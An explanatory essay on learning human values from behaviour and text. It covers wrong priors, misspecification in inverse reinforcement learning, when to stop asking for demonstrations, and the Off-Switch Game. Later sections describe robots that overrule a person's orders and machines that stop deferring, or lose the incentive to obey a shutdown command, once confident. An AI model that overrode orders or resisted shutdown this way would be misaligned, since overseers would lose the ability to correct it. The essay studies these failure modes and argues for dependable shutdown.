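Only one of Arcanjo and colleagues' seven datasets directly tests whether language models have learned more than how people talk about their choices. The London data record trips that people really made, while the other six datasets record what people said they would choose in a survey. If text taught models only how people talk about their choices, the language model's prior should have been of little use on the London data. It was correct for 61.9% of the trips, compared with 25% for guessing. But it trailed the prior from other people's choices by 16 points, the largest gap on any dataset. This could be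 because people's choices differ from what they say, or because London travel depends on local details that a general model doesn't have. One dataset isn't enough to settle the question, and this one concerns buses and cars, where people have less reason to flatter themselves than they do about kindness or honesty.

The reply is convincing against anyone who would use behaviour alone, but it doesn't make text a reliable record of values. Text and behaviour are most useful together because they tend to mislead in different ways. Suppose the learner with the flat prior has seen Ana take the long route once, which leaves the cat and the picture at 0.47 each. Ana then says she didn't want to wake the cat. People like to sound considerate, so suppose she would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it weren't. The probability that she cares about the cat rises to 0.73. This calculation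 depends on how often people claim to be more considerate than they are, and a language model trained only on what people write may get that number wrong.

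## What happens when the prior is wrong?

Suppose Ana really takes the long way for the picture (H3), but the learner's prior makes the cat (H2) 10 times as probable. More walks past the sleeping cat won't correct this, so the learner has to see her cross the house while the cat is elsewhere. Each time she still takes the long way, the odds in favour of the picture grow by a factor of about 7.4. After one such walk, the odds still favour the cat by 1.4 to 1, but after two they favour the picture by 5.5 to 1.

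| Prior odds, cat to picture | Long walks needed with the cat elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 7 |
| The picture has a probability of zero | No number is enough |

The number of walks needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so relatively few can overturn even a very lopsided prior if they provide the right evidence. The table assumes that Ana always takes the long way, but she would take the short way 12% of the time. Each of those walks cancels out a long one, so overturning odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about five walks on average. If she chose less reliably, with β = 0.5, each long walk would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and the learner would need at least seven walks.

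Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A learner that has never considered the picture attributes every long walk to chance. Ten long walks in a row have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion under H2, but they are just as improbable under H1, so the learner has no better hypothesis to switch to. This is misspecification, which means that none of the learner's hypotheses is true of the person.

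### Wrong about her options, her knowledge or her plans

A learner's hypotheses also include assumptions about how Ana chooses. If those assumptions are wrong, the learner can judge other values more likely than her real ones, even when her real values are among its hypotheses.

Suppose she cares only about time (H1), but the door on the short route is locked. The learner doesn't know about the lock and treats the long way as her choice. If it starts from the flat prior, five walks reduce its probability for H1 to about 1 in 44,000. Her walks contained no evidence about her values, yet the learner is now almost certain that H1 is false. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about a person's options can sometimes be catastrophic.

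Suppose Ana does care about the cat but doesn't know that it is sleeping upstairs today. She takes the long way to avoid waking it. A learner that assumes she knows where the cat is will count this as evidence for the picture explanation, and two such walks will overturn a correct prior of 10 to 1.

A learner can infer the wrong values from a long-term plan even when it understands such plans fairly well. Suppose Ana studies irregular verbs for 99 evenings and sits an exam on the hundredth. One hypothesis is that she loves verbs, which gives studying a probability of 0.999 each evening and the exam 0.001. The other, which is true, is that she wants to pass the exam. The learner underestimates how much work passing takes, so under this hypothesis it gives studying a probability of 0.9 each evening and the exam 0.99. The false hypothesis fits better, by about 31 to 1, because the small error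 about studying compounds over 99 evenings. An assistant that acted on this result would keep giving her verbs to learn after she had passed.

The calculation does not reveal the error in any of these cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that a wrong decision model still yields a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

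### Which errors are tolerable?

No account of how people choose will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much error in that account a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a learner that has unlimited data and must meet one of two standards. The lenient standard requires the learned reward function to make the same behaviour best as the real one does, while the strict standard requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

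| What the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates, lenient standard | Errors it tolerates, strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best action | None | Fails even without an error |
| The person follows the noisy choice formula | Any, if she gives every action some chance and the best one the highest | Only a wrong β |
| The person follows a close variant that also rewards varied behaviour | Some, but they are hard to describe | Only a wrong noise level |

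The noisy choice formula therefore does quite well. But all three models fail even the lenient standard if either the discount factor γ or the assumed effects of actions are wrong. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a small error of this kind would do only a little harm.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the learner's assumptions can lead to a large error in the reward function it infers. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour in the same order. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, it cannot guarantee that its inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about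 what actions lead to.

The house with the garden shows why. Ana's real reward is 1 point for each minute that she starts in the garden, and at γ = 0.9 the learner can't tell this from any reward function that shaping produces. If we give the garden a potential of 100, she gets 90 points for going out, −9 for each minute she stays out and −99 for coming back in. Going out and staying out is worth 9 points under both reward functions. Suppose the learner settles on the shaped one, and Ana's discount factor is really 0.91. Going out and staying out is then worth 10.1 points under her real reward function but −1 under the learned one, so a machine that plans with the learned reward function and the correct discount factor would keep her in the kitchen. If her discount factor were 0.901, a potential of 1,000 would have the same effect. Her behaviour doesn't limit the size of the potential, so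 some reward function that fits it will reverse the plan, however small the error in the discount factor.

A good prior would limit it, because hardly anyone gains 90 points from stepping into a garden and then loses 9 for every minute spent there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions a learner considers might avoid some of these failures, but they warn that the restricted set must still include the true reward function. A prior narrow enough to rule out the absurd reward for entering the garden could also rule out Ana's picture.

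They also prove that a small error in predicting what someone does can lead to a large error about what she wants, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. This happens when she has almost nothing at stake. Suppose Ana takes the first of two routes 50.5% of the time if she prefers it by 0.02 points, and 49.5% of the time if she prefers the second by the same amount. An error of one percentage point is then enough to reverse the learner's conclusion about which route she prefers. The mistake matters very little on these routes, but it could do more harm if the learner applied the reversed preference to a choice with higher stakes.

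All these results concern the worst case, and typical cases may be much better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Chan and colleagues found large errors in experiments with wrong models of human choice, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. The 2024 analysis also finds that a noisily rational model can tolerate an error only if the person behaves as the model predicts for someone whose values differ slightly from hers.

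*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a reward function close to the person's own explains their behaviour, the learned reward function carries over to new environments as well as the person's own does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This would cover Ana if she acted as though the cat slept a little more lightly than it does. It wouldn't cover the locked door, because no values close to "only time matters" would make her take the long way every day.

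*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a learner directly on behaviour from tasks where the rewards are already known. With this method, researchers don't have to write down a model of how people choose, but they need tasks where somebody can state the right answer, and those are rare for the values that matter most.

### Robots that overrule orders

A wrong prior does more damage if the machine can act against instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives a robot an order in each round, usually but not always a good one. The robot can obey, or it can infer her values from all her orders so far and do whatever serves them best. If its model of her is right, a robot that uses its whole posterior does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can correct her mistakes, though only by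 disobeying her.

The prior can make such a robot disregard orders. Suppose that the cat is elsewhere, Ana tells the robot to carry her tea past the picture, and the robot's prior favours the cat over the picture by 10 to 1. Her order raises the probability of the picture to 0.42 (leaving H1 aside). The long way is worth taking only if that probability is above one half, so the robot goes the short way. It obeys when she repeats the order. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1, it overrules her three times before it obeys, and if the prior gives the picture a probability of zero, it never obeys.

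Milli and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid some of this by ignoring its prior and choosing the values that make her orders most probable. This robot will obey her first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of her values would. It also behaves the same way whatever β it assumes. A robot that uses its prior needs the right β, because β determines how heavily it weighs her orders against the prior.

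Neither method helps if the robot lacks a feature she cares about. Suppose there are three routes of 4, 5 and 6 steps, the picture is on the 5-step route, and the robot's only feature is the number of steps. The 4-step route is best if she dislikes steps, and the 6-step route is best if she likes them. No weight makes the 5-step route better than both, so the robot has no reason to follow an order to take it.

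In simulations with 10 actions per round, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, because more orders were consistent with some set of weights. It still did better than the obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should risk including too many features rather than too few. This makes it harder to learn from few examples, because the robot has more to learn with every extra feature. A prior that puts most weights near zero reduces this problem, since each extra feature then requires fairly few additional examples.

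They also give a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order were the only one it had received. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying instead of trusting its own estimate. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The simulated people all followed the noisy choice formula, so the results don't show how well the test would work on people with systematic biases.

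### Priors from the wrong population

A prior that is accurate for the people it came from can be wrong for the people a machine serves. Much of what psychologists know comes from a narrow group. Jeffrey Arnett found that 96% of the samples in six leading American psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, and 68% from the United States. Joseph Henrich and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that those countries held about 12% of the world's population. A decade later, Arnett and two colleagues found that around 60% of the samples in the same journals Arnett had first studied were still American.

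Such a prior leads to wrong inferences about people whose customs differ from those in the samples. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Henrich and colleagues ran it in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum. Among the Au and the Gnau in Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half. The researchers linked these refusals to local customs that oblige anyone who accepts a large gift to repay it.

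A prior based on American students could be wrong in either of two ways. If it includes obligation as a feature but gives it too little weight, seeing a few people refuse money will correct the weight. If it leaves obligation out, the learner can only treat the refusals as mistakes or conclude that the people who refused dislike money.

A prior with the wrong average also produces errors that all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across people as random errors would. After four observations of the lodger who didn't mind waking the cat, the learner still overestimated the penalty he placed on waking it by 2 points. If the typical person in a new country were like him, the learner would make the same error about the population as a whole. Biases that a reward model inherits from its base model would have the same effect.

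This is fairly easy to repair once somebody suspects it. With four such readings from each of 25 people in the new country, a developer could estimate a separate local average to within about 0.3 points. But the developer has to know which people to treat as a separate group, and country may be the wrong way to group them if the difference is between villages and cities.

### Can a learner notice its own error?

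The simplest protection is never to set a hypothesis's probability to zero. If a learner gives the picture hypothesis a probability of 1%, the other hypotheses lose almost no probability, and three long walks with the cat elsewhere are enough to make the picture hypothesis the most probable.

Nobody can list every reason Ana might have, so the learner could also reserve 1% of its prior for a catch-all hypothesis that she has some other reason. This hypothesis would give each route a probability of 0.5. If the learner's other hypotheses don't include the picture, each long walk with the cat elsewhere favours the catch-all over the cat by about 4 to 1, and the catch-all becomes more probable after four such walks. The learner then knows that it doesn't understand Ana, but not what she wants, so it should ask her or do as she says.

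Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a related method for robots that learn from demonstrations and from people pushing the robot's arm. Their robot estimates how well its hypotheses can explain what the person did, and relies less on the person's input when none of them explains it well. With this method, the robot in Ana's house would estimate β along with her values. If she keeps taking the long way while the cat is elsewhere, the best value of β under H2 is zero, meaning H2 explains nothing about her choices.

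A poor fit can have other causes, such as Ana being tired and choosing carelessly. The greater weakness is that a wrong hypothesis can fit well. H2 fits well as long as the cat sleeps on the short route, and neither a catch-all nor an estimate of β will then give any reason to doubt it.

The learner could expose this kind of error by asking about situations in which its hypotheses disagree, but it uses the same prior to calculate how much information it expects to gain from a question. Asking which way Ana would go if the cat were elsewhere had an expected gain of 0.47 bits when the cat and the picture were equally likely. The gain falls to 0.17 bits at 10 to 1 for the cat, 0.002 bits at 1,000 to 1, and zero if the picture has a probability of zero. A learner that is confident in the wrong hypothesis therefore has little reason to ask the question that would correct it. One remedy is to choose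 some questions as if the prior were flat, which wastes a few questions when the prior is right.

### Stopping too early

A machine that learns from few examples also needs to know when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot decide this for itself. After each demonstration, the robot:

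1. Draws many reward functions from its posterior.
2. Calculates how much its current plan would lose under each one, compared with the best plan.
3. Divides this by what random behaviour would lose.
4. Stops asking if the result is below a chosen threshold for at least 95% of the draws, with an extra margin for sampling error.

In a study with 11 people from a university campus, the method let the robot stop after fewer demonstrations than a simpler rule, which held back every fifth demonstration to check the robot's plan. On a small grid, the robot stopped after seeing what to do in 22% of the states, compared with 64% under the simpler rule. In a driving game, the figures were 25% and 60%. Participants' ratings of the final plans did not differ significantly between the two approaches. In simulations with careless teachers, the method's decisions about when to stop stayed over 95% accurate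 until about 30% of the demonstrations were poor.

Trinh and colleagues tested noisy demonstrations but not a wrong prior, and they assume that the robot and the person share the same features. With a wrong prior, their test is likely to pass too early, because every reward function it checks comes from the learner's own posterior. Suppose the machine must choose a route while the cat is elsewhere, and its prior favours the cat explanation (H2) over H3 by 1,000 to 1. It plans to take the short route, which loses nothing under H2 but loses 2 points under H3, twice as much as choosing at random. Only about 0.1% of the draws from the posterior are H3, so the machine passes the test before it has seen Ana take a step.

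More demonstrations of the usual walk would not help. Trinh and colleagues also let the robot request demonstrations where its possible loss was largest, which cut the number of states it needed by about 13%. But the robot estimates that loss from the same posterior, so the estimate misses the same errors.

The possibility of a wrong prior strengthens the case for the rule that held back demonstrations. If one of them shows Ana taking the long way when the cat is elsewhere, it contradicts the plan whatever the prior was. The extra demonstrations give some protection against a wrong prior, provided they come from varied situations. This may not be worth the trouble for a machine that only carries tea, but it would be for one that makes medical decisions.

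### Deferring only while in doubt

Some researchers hope that uncertainty itself will keep a machine safe by giving it a reason to let people correct its mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2017) formalised this idea with a robot that can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off or let a person decide.

Suppose a plan gains Ana 4 points if the machine is right about her values and loses her 6 if it is wrong, and the machine estimates a 70% chance that it is right. Going ahead is worth 1 point on average. If the machine lets Ana decide and she always judges correctly, the average rises to 2.8 points, because she will stop the plan whenever it is bad. Even if she judges correctly only 88% of the time, letting her decide is worth about 2.2 points.

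This advantage disappears as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% sure it is right, going ahead is worth 3.99 points and letting Ana decide is worth 3.52, because she might stop a good plan by mistake. With these numbers, the machine stops deferring to her once its confidence passes about 92%.

A machine that defers to a person only because it is uncertain about her values has no reason to continue once it has learned everything it thinks it can learn from her. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine may still be uncertain, but if it doesn't expect her to resolve that uncertainty, it will follow its own best guess. Milli and colleagues similarly prove that as their robot's estimate of a person's values approaches the truth, the robot ends up obeying only the orders that are best for her.

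A machine should defer to Ana less as it learns what she values, provided that its prior gave the truth some probability and its account of how she chooses is about right. It will then overrule only her mistakes, and she will be better off. But in the locked-door example, the learner became almost certain of something false after five walks, and a machine in that state would treat Ana's objections as slips. Deference based on uncertainty is therefore weakest when the machine is confidently wrong, which is when she most needs to be able to stop it.

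Ryan Carey made this point in 2018 using Milli and colleagues' framework. He constructed cases in which an error in the set of reward functions a machine considers removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for machines that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked component works, rather than that the entire prior is right. Such a machine would also switch off when Ana pressed the button by mistake. If it was bringing her tea, the tea would go cold. Even where the stakes are higher, it seems reasonable to accept mistaken shutdowns until somebody can show that the machine's prior is right about her.
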